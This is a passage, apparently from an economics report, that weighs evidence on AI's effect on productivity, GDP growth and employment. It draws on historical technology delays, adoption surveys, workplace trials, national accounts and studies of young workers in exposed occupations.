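The company's measured productivity falls by 10 percent and later rises to 3 percent above where it began, so a graph of it looks like a J. The company never became less efficient, because in each of the first two years it made $1 million worth of ordering system as well as $9 million worth of goods. Its TFP didn't rise in year 3 either, because the extra $300,000 is a normal 15 percent return on a $2 million asset. Official statistics would miss the asset and record a productivity gain.

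For a whole economy, the error depends on whether this hidden investment is growing faster than the stock of assets it has built. Suppose measured investment in AI is 2 percent of GDP and each dollar comes with two dollars of hidden investment. If hidden investment grows by 50 percent a year and the stock by 30 percent, official figures understate TFP growth by about 0.8 percentage points (0.02 × 2 × (0.50 − 0.30)). The error disappears when the two grow at the same rate and reverses if investment grows more slowly than the stock.

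Hidden assets are hard to measure because firms don't record them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer their value from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, they may be counting the hidden ones. But they may also be paying for market power or being too optimistic, and excessive optimism is a serious problem with AI companies.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this method to estimate that US TFP was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The correction adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates, but official TFP growth slowed by 1.3 points after 2005. Hidden investment therefore explains little of the slowdown that followed the computer boom.

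Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures are only limited evidence that AI won't pay off. They are also a poor reason to expect a boom, since spending on a technology that never pays off lowers measured productivity at first too. The dip should be smaller if AI builds the software and trains the staff itself, because fewer people would have to leave their normal work.

### Are the delays getting shorter?

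Steam took even longer than electricity. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) finds that steam's contribution to British growth was small before 1830 and peaked about a hundred years after James Watt's engine. Steam reached its potential only when high-pressure engines spread after 1850. The early engines were a poor guide to the later ones, so we should be careful about judging AI by the models of 2023.

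That gives a delay of about 100 years for steam, 40 for electricity (counting from Edison's first power stations) and roughly 25 to 30 for computers (from the microprocessor to the boom). The apparent trend towards shorter delays depends on when we start counting. Jones allows fifty years for both electricity and computers. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares all three technologies and finds that computers were already contributing a relatively large amount before 1995. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists had expected more so soon.

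Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) provides better evidence that adoption delays are shrinking. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

AI fits that pattern. According to Appel and colleagues, AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. (Anthropic, which published their report, has an interest in AI adoption looking fast.) But these figures measure only how soon people start using a technology. Factories had plenty of electric motors by 1919, yet most of the productivity gain was still to come. There is much weaker historical evidence that the delay between adopting a technology and reorganizing work around it has become shorter.

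### Why US growth stayed near 2 percent

US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year through all the great inventions of the past 150 years. The simplest conclusion is that AI won't change that rate either. Some of those inventions transformed daily life without speeding up growth, which is a strong argument against assuming that an important technology must do so.

In *The Great Inflection*, a debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy describes a mechanism that would produce this record. He imagines research as a large number of tasks, all of them necessary. Ideas get harder to find, so each task takes 1 percent more hours every year. Machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then has 1 percent more people, which offsets the extra hours, so growth stays at 2 percent.

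In the same sketch, growth would stop being steady if machines took over 5 percent of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1 percent. Research would speed up by about 4 percent a year, and growth would reach 3 percent after ten years and about 4.6 percent after twenty. This estimate is a little high, because faster research would also use up the easy ideas sooner. So 150 years of steady growth is good evidence about automation at the old pace, but we can infer little from it about a pace five times as fast.

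Tamay Besiroglu thinks AI will break the pattern. Earlier machines each took over a small part of production and needed expensive changes around them, while AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once. In 2023 he put the chance of explosive growth lasting a decade or more at 65 percent if AI could do most human work. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

Jones also suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI may be the next to do so. He calls this the pessimistic view, but it would mean that growth figures understate AI's value. If growth would have fallen to 1 percent without AI, AI could add a full percentage point a year and we would still see only the usual 2 percent. The weak productivity growth after 2005 makes this view easier to believe. If he is right, estimates of AI's effect that assume 2 percent growth without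 it may be too low.

### When growth itself sped up

The US record starts after the most important change, when the Industrial Revolution made steady growth normal. For most of history before that, output per person hardly grew. Besiroglu adds that farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, which would make at least two large accelerations.

His explanation is that more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output could feed more people. This loop weakened in the twentieth century because population can't grow by more than a few percent a year, however rich people are. AI workers could restart it, which electricity and ordinary computers couldn't do because people still had to come up with the ideas.

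*Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) credits technology with the entire acceleration in British labour productivity, yet productivity grew slowly for decades after the famous inventions. Wages stagnated for about half a century while industry expanded. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a good precedent for a change in the growth rate, but not for one within five years. We can't infer much about AI from that slowness, however, because it depended on how fast the population could grow and how fast people could build the first railways and factories.

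East Asia is the better precedent for rapid growth. China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea all had periods of growth at or near 10 percent a year. At that rate an economy doubles about every seven years, and these countries retrained workers, built cities and rewrote laws as they grew. Their experience counts strongly against the view that institutions can never keep up with rapid growth.

But these countries were catching up, using machines and methods that others had already developed. David and Wright noticed the same advantage in the spread of electricity. Britain was late to build a national grid, but it completed most of it between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones.

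A firm that adopts AI late could be in Britain's position. Once a few law firms have worked out how to charge for AI's work and who checks it, others can copy them, perhaps with AI doing much of the copying. Adoption could then be slow for several years, while the first firms solve these problems, and fast afterwards. This catch-up would end once most firms had reached the best current practice, because nobody can copy a technology that doesn't exist yet.

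Britain's experience also shows that fast diffusion doesn't guarantee large gains, so in the TFP formula *d* can be high while *a* is low. British manufacturing TFP grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright think part of the reason is that US factories could hire many high-school graduates, who found it easier to learn a series of new routines. Britain's old apprenticeships were declining, and it hadn't replaced them.

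### How far the comparisons go

David and Wright warned against using electricity to predict the path of computers. In 1999 they thought it was too early to be disappointed by computers' effect on productivity, but they didn't think this meant that a productivity surge was coming, or that it would follow the same timing as the one in the 1920s, because that depended on decisions firms and governments hadn't made yet.

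Four years after ChatGPT, weak productivity growth can't rule out the fast scenarios, because it would have led people to dismiss electricity and computers at the same stage. Rapid adoption is also consistent with the slow ones, since factories bought electric motors long before they used them well. The comparison also suffers from selection bias, because we remember the long delays of electricity and computers as a result of their eventual success. These cases don't show how often promising technologies disappoint.

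History is least useful for estimating the chance of explosive growth, because no earlier technology could do most of the work of putting itself into use or inventing its successor. If AI can't do these things either, electricity and computers are good guides, and growth 1 or 2 percentage points higher for about a decade would be a normal result. If it can, the main reason for the long delays with electricity and computers no longer applies, though AI would still have to wait for licensing boards, courts and physical experiments.

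## How widely AI is used at work and how much it saves

Factories had electric motors long before they gained much from them, so counting the people and firms that have AI doesn't show how far it has spread through their work. Published figures for AI use range from about 5 percent to nearly 90 percent because they count different things. Four measures often get confused:

| What it counts | Latest US figure | Date |
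|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI | 61% of adults aged 18 to 64; 41% of workers use it for work | August 2026 |
| Firms that report using AI | 25% | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 |
| Working hours spent with generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| Task instances done with AI | About 10% of the work AI can affect, or 1.4% of all work (an estimate) | Mid-2026 |

### People, firms, hours and tasks

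The figures for people and hours come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses a national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports higher use in the May survey, at 45.2 percent of workers and 6.3 percent of hours. One lower reading in August could be noise or an effect of the summer holidays. Worldwide, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That is about one person in seven, but it includes people who use AI outside work, such as students getting help with essays.

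The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises this to 32 percent, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. The unweighted share has since climbed fairly steadily, from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 percent by 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that tracks the Census figures.

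Older Census figures aren't comparable with these. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", then broadened the question to any business function. As Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the share of large companies answering yes rose from around 12 percent in September 2025 to around 30 percent by February 2026, and much of that increase probably comes from the new wording. In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence", because a presidential order required federal agencies to use that term for AI, but the result hardly changed.

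Surveys of executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The consulting firm McKinsey puts the share of organisations using AI at nearly nine in ten, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36 percent of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the figure covers only Ramp's sample. The Census figure is the best of these for the whole economy because it includes the small firms that the others mostly miss.

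Nobody counts task instances directly, so the 10 percent in the table is Korinek and colleagues' estimate, which they derived from the Census figures.

### How use can be wide and shallow

Most people who use AI at work don't use it every day. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 percent of workers have used it on the job. Of those, 70 percent had used it in the past week and 24 percent had used it every day, or 39 and 13 percent of all workers. Another survey, of 23,717 employees, covered in The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*, also found that 13 percent use it daily. In the tracker's August figures, the average worker who uses AI spends about 13 percent of their work hours using it, or about five hours of a 40-hour week.

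AI use is also uneven within each kind of work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they regularly did, and which they did with AI. It calls use "widespread but shallow" because workers use AI for many tasks, but for most of those tasks fewer than half of the workers use it. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) finds that 25 to 57 percent of the workers who do a task use AI for it, depending on the task. If 40 percent of the lawyers who review leases use AI, and each of them uses it for one lease in four, the diffusion share for lease review is 10 percent.

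The 10 percent figure is uncertain because it depends on how much work AI could affect. If the 5.3 percent of hours that people spend using AI all fell within the 14 percent of work that Korinek and colleagues count as affected, the diffusion share would be 38 percent. If AI could already help with half of all work, the same hours would give a share of about 11 percent. So diffusion looks slow compared with what AI could probably do, but fairly quick compared with the uses people have found for it.

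An hour counted as "with AI" can also consist of one question and fifty-five minutes of ordinary work, so the 38 percent is probably too high. But the 14 percent relies on a measure built from conversations with Claude, and Bick and colleagues list that measure among several they consider likely to be inaccurate. The software that sorts such conversations usually has no information about the user's job, so it assigns too many of them to generic tasks. For example, over 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers.

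Ratings of what AI could do are also an imperfect guide to how much people use it. Bick and colleagues find that the main ratings explain between 7 and 44 percent of the differences in use between tasks. Clerical workers use AI less than the ratings suggest, possibly because of privacy rules or weaker computer skills, while people with a lot of freedom in their jobs use it more. Most of the modest estimates of growth from AI start from ratings like these.

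### Is it spreading quickly?

According to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time personal computers (PCs) took. In late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming had found that it was spreading at work only about as fast as PCs had. The comparison makes AI adoption look somewhat more impressive than it is, because employers had to buy PCs, while anyone who already has a computer can try a chatbot for free.

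The amount of work people do with AI has grown more slowly. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of working hours spent using AI rose by about half, from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would reach nearly two and a half times its mid-2026 level by 2030. Even in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, the share of work done with AI nearly triples over the same period.

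Few hours spent using AI would make diffusion look slow, but hours are becoming a worse measure of how much work AI does as it does more on its own. For example, a programmer who gives an agent a task in the evening and reads the result the next morning may spend ten minutes with AI and get a day's work from it.

The Census estimate of the share of firms using AI rose by nearly 8 percentage points in a year. If it kept rising at that rate, half of US firms would use AI by early 2030. Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that their plans at the start of 2025 matched actual use by the end of June. In the winter of 2025–26, firms' answers implied that 22 percent would be using AI within six months, and by July almost 22 percent were.

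The largest firms are the most likely to use AI, but size matters less among smaller firms. According to Willison's chart of the Census data, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the autumn of 2026, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine employees and 23.3 percent of those with one to four. By the start of 2026, 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, finance and professional services already used it.

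By 1 November 2026, 25.3 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly above the rate for all firms, though nursing homes and other residential care lagged far behind doctors' offices. The overall rate is surprising, because liability and licensing should slow adoption in health care. But the businesses that use AI may not be using it for much. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 20,275 US workers that summer. Only 26 percent of those in health care and social assistance said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 74 percent in information and technology. Rules don't explain the whole gap, because some of it comes from hands-on care that a chatbot can't do.

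### Delegated and assisted work

Whether AI does work alone or helps a person do it matters mainly for wages. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Appel and colleagues class a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task and Claude mostly completes it, and as augmentation if the user is learning, checking their own work or improving a draft with Claude.

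Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of "directive" conversations, in which people hand over a task with little back-and-forth, rose from 27 to 39 percent, and automation overtook augmentation for the first time. The shift could mean that the models had improved or that users had learned to trust them. But augmentation was back in front, at 52 percent, in the index's January 2026 report. Use through companies' own software is much more automated.

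The data cover only one company's users, who aren't typical workers. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 36 percent of Claude's use in the chat service in 2025. Claude also classifies the conversations, and when Appel and colleagues reclassified them with an older Claude model, the share classified as automation fell from 49 to 45 percent.

A conversation that looks like automation doesn't necessarily replace a worker. If a lawyer tells Claude to draft a letter, then corrects and signs it, Anthropic's method may count the draft as automated, even though the lawyer keeps the job and the fee. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 percent of the firms and workers using AI relied on it only to assist with tasks, and that AI had reduced employment at 2 percent of firms. Epoch AI asked a different question and found more substitution, with 20 percent of workers saying AI now handled at least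 one task they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

### What trials have found

The best-known trial is reported in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied about 5,200 customer support agents at a large software company. An AI tool suggested replies that agents could use or ignore during chats with customers. The company gave the tool to groups of agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. Agents with the tool solved about 15 percent more problems per hour.

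New and less skilled agents gained roughly 30 percent. The most experienced agents got only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The tool had learned from past chats, so it seems to have passed on know-how that new agents usually take months to pick up. This is some evidence that AI can learn what nobody has written down, at least where a company records its conversations.

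*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combines three experiments with a total of 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave a coding assistant to a randomly selected group of developers. Those with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a plausible range of about 6 to 46 percent. The researchers measured completed tasks by counting finished bundles of code changes, which is a poor measure of how valuable the changes were.

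METR got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on, and those tasks took 19 percent longer. The developers knew their projects very well, and they lost time writing prompts, waiting for answers and fixing the AI's code when it wasn't good enough.

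The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster. Afterwards they still believed, mistakenly, that it had made them 20 percent faster, so any survey that asks workers how much time AI saves them may be wrong too.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less. Neither result rules out zero effect. But many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some held back tasks they especially wanted to use it for. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most. In February 2026, METR wrote that developers were probably benefiting more from AI than a year earlier, and that it was changing the trial's design.

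The slowdown in the first trial is therefore poor evidence about today's models. But it shows that a model can do well on tests without helping an expert, and the support agents' results suggest the same.

### Why conversations suggest larger savings

Korinek and colleagues put the current gain per task, *a*, at 0.30 to 0.45, far below the 1.6 estimated from conversations with Claude. A gain of 1.6 would mean that people work five times as fast, finishing a ninety-minute task in eighteen minutes.

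That estimate comes from having Claude read conversations and judge how long the work would have taken without AI. It doesn't count work done after the conversation ends. If a lawyer spends 18 minutes reviewing a lease with AI and another 40 checking the result against the lease, the job takes 58 minutes instead of 90. The gain is then 0.44, within the range from trials.

People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, while a trial counts all the work that arrives. A support agent who saved 80 percent of the time on a fifth of her chats, and nothing on the rest, would save only 16 percent overall. And people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. When a manager asks for a chart he would otherwise have skipped, the log records an hour saved even though his working day is no shorter.

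Household surveys support the lower range. In August 2026, workers spent 5.3 percent of their hours using AI and estimated that it saved them another 2.1 percent. Without AI, the same work would have taken 7.4 percent of their hours, so AI cut the time by 28 percent, a gain of about 0.33 log points. These are workers' own guesses, but it's reassuring that they are close to the trial results.

However, the estimates from these trials may now be too low. The support workers had a tool built on a model from before ChatGPT, and most of the coding trials tested assistants that completed a few lines at a time. An AI agent that works alone for hours could save far more time, if the person who receives the work can check it quickly.

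### From saved time to output

Time savings from AI have given productivity a small boost so far. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, which uses the same household survey, shows savings rising from 1.6 percent of working hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2 percent a year later. If workers had turned every saved hour into equally valuable work, that increase would have added about half a percentage point to labour productivity growth over the year. This is below the 1 to 2 points in the diffusion-limited scenario, and the actual gain was probably smaller.

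The savings are also uneven. Lazer and colleagues found that 8 percent of workers account for half the hours saved. When they valued each hour by household income, 10 percent of workers accounted for 68 percent of the total value. Most workers could therefore notice very little while a few people in well-paid jobs completely change how they work.

A saved hour helps a firm only if someone uses it for work the firm needs. Suppose AI saves a lawyer an hour reviewing a deal. If she goes home early, she is better off but GDP is no higher. If her partner spends that hour checking the AI's work, nobody gains. And if the review wasn't delaying the deal, finishing the review sooner doesn't bring in the next client.

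Much of the time saved seems to go back into work. Fortune (2026) reports that workers often use it for more tasks, that time spent on some tasks has increased by as much as 346 percent, and that hours of deep focus have fallen by 2 percent. Lazer and colleagues found that 66 percent of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI also said their employer now expects more from them, compared with 25 percent of those who said only a few people use it. Higher expectations don't guarantee more useful output, since staff can respond by producing longer reports that someone else has to read.

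In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to payroll records. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average. But the researchers found no change in pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. AI also created extra work for some people, such as teachers who had to check whether pupils had written their own homework. The data stop about two years after ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover agents.

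Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey also reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. This isn't surprising, because the executives themselves use AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. At the 28 percent saving from the household survey, that would free up about 35 minutes a week, or 1.5 percent of a 40-hour week, which few managers could detect in a firm's results.

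The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under 0.5 percent a year. They expect output to rise by 0.8 percent and employment to fall by 0.7 percent, so about half the gain would come from doing the same work with fewer people.

Bonney and colleagues found that US firms tended to do better commercially when they used AI in more business functions, used it for more tasks, and invested more in it. But successful firms have more money to spend on AI and often have better managers, so this doesn't show that AI caused their success.

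In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a study of more than 12,000 European firms, Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent, with no fall in employment. They predicted each firm's AI use from that of similar firms in the United States, so that a European firm's own success couldn't explain its adoption. The estimate is much higher than most executives report, but the survey counted big-data analysis together with AI, so part of the gain probably comes from older software. The gains were larger at firms that had also invested in software, data and staff training.

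## What growth, productivity and employment figures show so far

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. That is not far below the 5.4 percent in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario for 2030, but it covers only one quarter, and quarterly rates vary widely. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports rates of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Over the four quarters to September 2026, the economy grew by about 2.2 percent, close to the 2 percent of the no-AI path. For the fourth quarter, Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites an estimate of 2.9 percent.

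Statisticians also revise these figures substantially. The government first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. It put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026*, then at 2.2 percent in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' third estimate a month later. Revisions of 0.7 and 0.9 points are nearly as large as the smallest boost in the diffusion-limited range, so one good or bad quarter is very weak evidence about AI's effect on growth.

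### Growth from building data centres

AI can raise GDP before people get much work done with it, because companies have to build the data centres first. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports a first estimate that US business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter. Investment in information processing equipment grew by 37.4 percent, in software by 9.6 percent and in research and development by 7.5 percent.

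Much of that equipment comes from abroad, which reduces its effect on US GDP. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on chips and servers from Asia. Statisticians add the $10 billion to investment and subtract the $6 billion as imports, so GDP rises by the $4 billion that went to builders, electricians and other US suppliers. They subtract the imports because another country produced them, not because the chips harmed the economy.

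The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows imports rising faster than in the second quarter. The Chinese financial news report *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026) puts the amount subtracted from growth for higher imports at about 2.6 percentage points. That figure covers all imports, including cars and clothes, but it helps explain why purchases by US consumers and businesses grew by 5.8 percent while US output grew by 4.3 percent.

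*An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, tries to isolate the building boom's effect on growth. It adds up investment in data centres and power, information processing equipment, software, and research. This spending contributed 0.4 percentage points to growth in an average year from 2007 to 2019, and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. Only the extra 0.35 points or so could plausibly come from AI, and imports reduce that further. EPI thinks a third or more of the equipment could be imported.

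A rough version of the same calculation for the third quarter of 2026 gives a larger number. EPI puts these kinds of investment at 7.7 percent of GDP. Suppose equipment was a quarter of that and grew by 37.4 percent, while the rest grew by about 8.5 percent. Together they would have added 1.2 percentage points to growth, 0.8 more than usual. If two thirds of the equipment was imported, subtracting those imports reduces the extra contribution to about 0.3 points. AI investment therefore made a real but fairly small contribution to the quarter's growth.

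This kind of growth also needs spending to keep rising. If a country spends $500 billion on data centres two years in a row, the second year's spending adds nothing to growth. Some of the workers and money may also come from other projects. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centres drew resources away from home building, which fell by 3.3 percent, although Wiseman blames high mortgage rates for the fall.

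AI can also raise GDP before it is put to use, by pushing up share prices. People who feel richer spend more, typically about 2 cents a year for each extra dollar of shares. EPI considers this spending a bigger support for the economy so far than the data centres. It estimates that a $10 trillion fall in the value of shares would cut spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. EPI also points out that AI could make the economy far more productive and still earn its developers little profit. Share prices, and the spending they support, could then fall.

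### Output per hour

If people are getting more done with AI, output per hour should rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these growth rates for US businesses outside farming:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

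In November the bureau had put the last figure at 2.1 percent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020.

Productivity growth has improved by 0.8 percentage points since the 2010s, almost enough to reach the diffusion-limited range. But the improvement is measured from three years before ChatGPT came out, and growth over the past year was barely faster than the average since 2019. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

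AI could still have made a small contribution. Korinek and colleagues' inputs imply that it has raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total. Over three years, that is roughly 0.1 points a year, less than the bureau's 0.3-point revision from 2.1 to 2.4.

A very large effect is much harder to reconcile with the figures. Even if AI caused all productivity growth above the 1.5 percent rate of the 2010s, it would have added only 0.9 points over the past year. For AI to be adding 2 or 3 points, productivity growth from everything else would have to be close to zero or negative. Uncounted investment, which causes the J-curve, could hide part of a gain, so a boost of about a point and no boost are both possible.

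Output per hour at companies outside finance rose 5.0 percent over the year, which looks more like rapid automation than the other figures in the release do. But these companies are a large part of the nonfarm business sector, where productivity rose 2.4 percent. Even if they were only half of that sector, productivity in the other half must have been roughly flat. Differences in how statisticians measure the two groups' output probably explain part of the gap. Productivity at factories fell 0.1 percent.

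### Why a fast-growing AI sector barely shows in GDP

*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) directly estimates the AI sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of US GDP. It estimates that this output, adjusted for quality, grows by roughly 2,600 percent a year. Korinek works at the University of Virginia and Anthropic, and Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. The newsletter Import AI, which summarises the paper, notes that Korinek did most of the work before he joined Anthropic.

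The growth rate depends on what they count:

| US AI sector, 2025 | Growth on 2024 | Multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 143% | 2.4 |
| Computing capacity | More than 200% | More than 3 |
| AI output adjusted for quality | 2,271% | 24 |

Spending rose from $90 billion to $219 billion. Capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more for each dollar, as Conversable Economist explains in *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026). Quality-adjusted output grew faster still, because better methods get more out of each chip. Korinek and McKelvey estimate this last part from how much the price of reaching a given test score falls, along with assumptions about how much cheaper training has become. (The headline figure of 2,600 percent comes from a slightly different calculation, and *Measuring the AI economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives more than 2,500 percent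 for both 2024 and 2025.)

If output rose 24-fold while spending rose 2.4-fold, the price of a unit of AI fell by about 90 percent in a year. GDP mostly measures the spending. A law firm that paid $1,000 last year to have AI review its leases might now pay $100 for the same work, which would cut its supplier's revenue by $900. AI that a business buys is also an input, like paper or electricity, so it counts toward GDP only through what the business sells.

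Taken literally, the quality adjustment would add roughly 1.6 percentage points to growth in 2025, because AI averaged about 0.5 percent of GDP over the two years and its adjusted output rose 24-fold (0.005 × ln 24). But adding those points to the official figure would be a mistake. When reaching a given test score becomes ten times cheaper, a lease review doesn't become ten times as valuable to the client. And if AI lets the firm review more leases, the firm's output already includes those reviews, so adding the AI's output as well would count them twice.

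Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to keep GDP and publish separate "satellite accounts" for AI alongside it. They worry that AI may replace workers, whereas semiconductors and the internet mostly made workers more useful, and that a government that taxes wages would want some warning if this happened. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) lists other things the statistics miss, including changes in the quality of services. If a lawyer catches more errors for the same fee, for example, measured output doesn't rise.

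These gaps make weak GDP growth poor evidence that AI is useless, but they couldn't hide an economy-wide boom. If AI and robots were doing most work and output were growing by 15 percent a year, people would be buying far more houses, cars and medical care, which statisticians count fairly well.

### Jobs and unemployment

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. The labour force has shrunk by 1 million in a year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026).

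Economists quoted by Rainey disagree about what this means. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one, so employers can't find people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union thinks employers have stopped hiring. The pay figures fit her view better, because employers desperate for staff would be raising wages quickly, and hourly pay rose by only 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent.

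Neither view depends on AI. With unemployment at 4.0 percent, AI can't have already left masses of people out of work and looking for jobs. The official rate excludes anyone who lost a job to AI and gave up looking. But as EPI argues, if firms were replacing many workers and still producing as much, output per hour would jump, and so far it hasn't. The building boom also creates jobs that could hide some losses. Factories added 13,000 jobs in November, helped by AI investment, and construction firms added 8,000.

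### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI reduces employment is a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers of different ages in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. After generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. Older workers saw little effect.

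A *relative* fall of 13 percent in employment can mean that the exposed group lost less than 13 percent of its jobs. If employment fell by 6 percent in the exposed group and rose by 8 percent in the comparison group, the relative fall would be 13 percent (0.94 / 1.08 = 0.87). Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which Karger and colleagues read as a sign that firms were using fewer, more experienced people. That would make sense if AI can do a junior lawyer's work on a lease but a senior lawyer still has to check it.

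Humlum and Vestergaard, whose Danish study found no effect on average pay or hours, found the same decline among young workers. But the decline was not clearly linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were the cause, firms that use it should have cut back more on young staff than firms that don't. Something else, such as weaker demand for what those occupations produce, may have affected both kinds of firm.

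This is a serious objection to the American finding, but it isn't conclusive. A firm that hasn't officially adopted AI may still stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, and its staff may already use chatbots on their own.

In a third study, Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025) examined whether the mix of occupations across the US workforce has changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. They found it broadly stable. That result rules out a large reshuffling of jobs, but not the loss that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen describe. If young workers in the most exposed occupations make up 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall in their employment would remove about a quarter of one percent of all jobs. That loss would barely change the national mix, though it would matter a lot to people leaving university.

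Karger and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Davis that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there haven't fallen. EPI notes that unemployment among the youngest graduates rose in 2024, as it did for everyone else. The drop in entry-level employment is probably real, since it appears in two countries, but it is still unclear how much of it AI caused.

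### Workers' share of income

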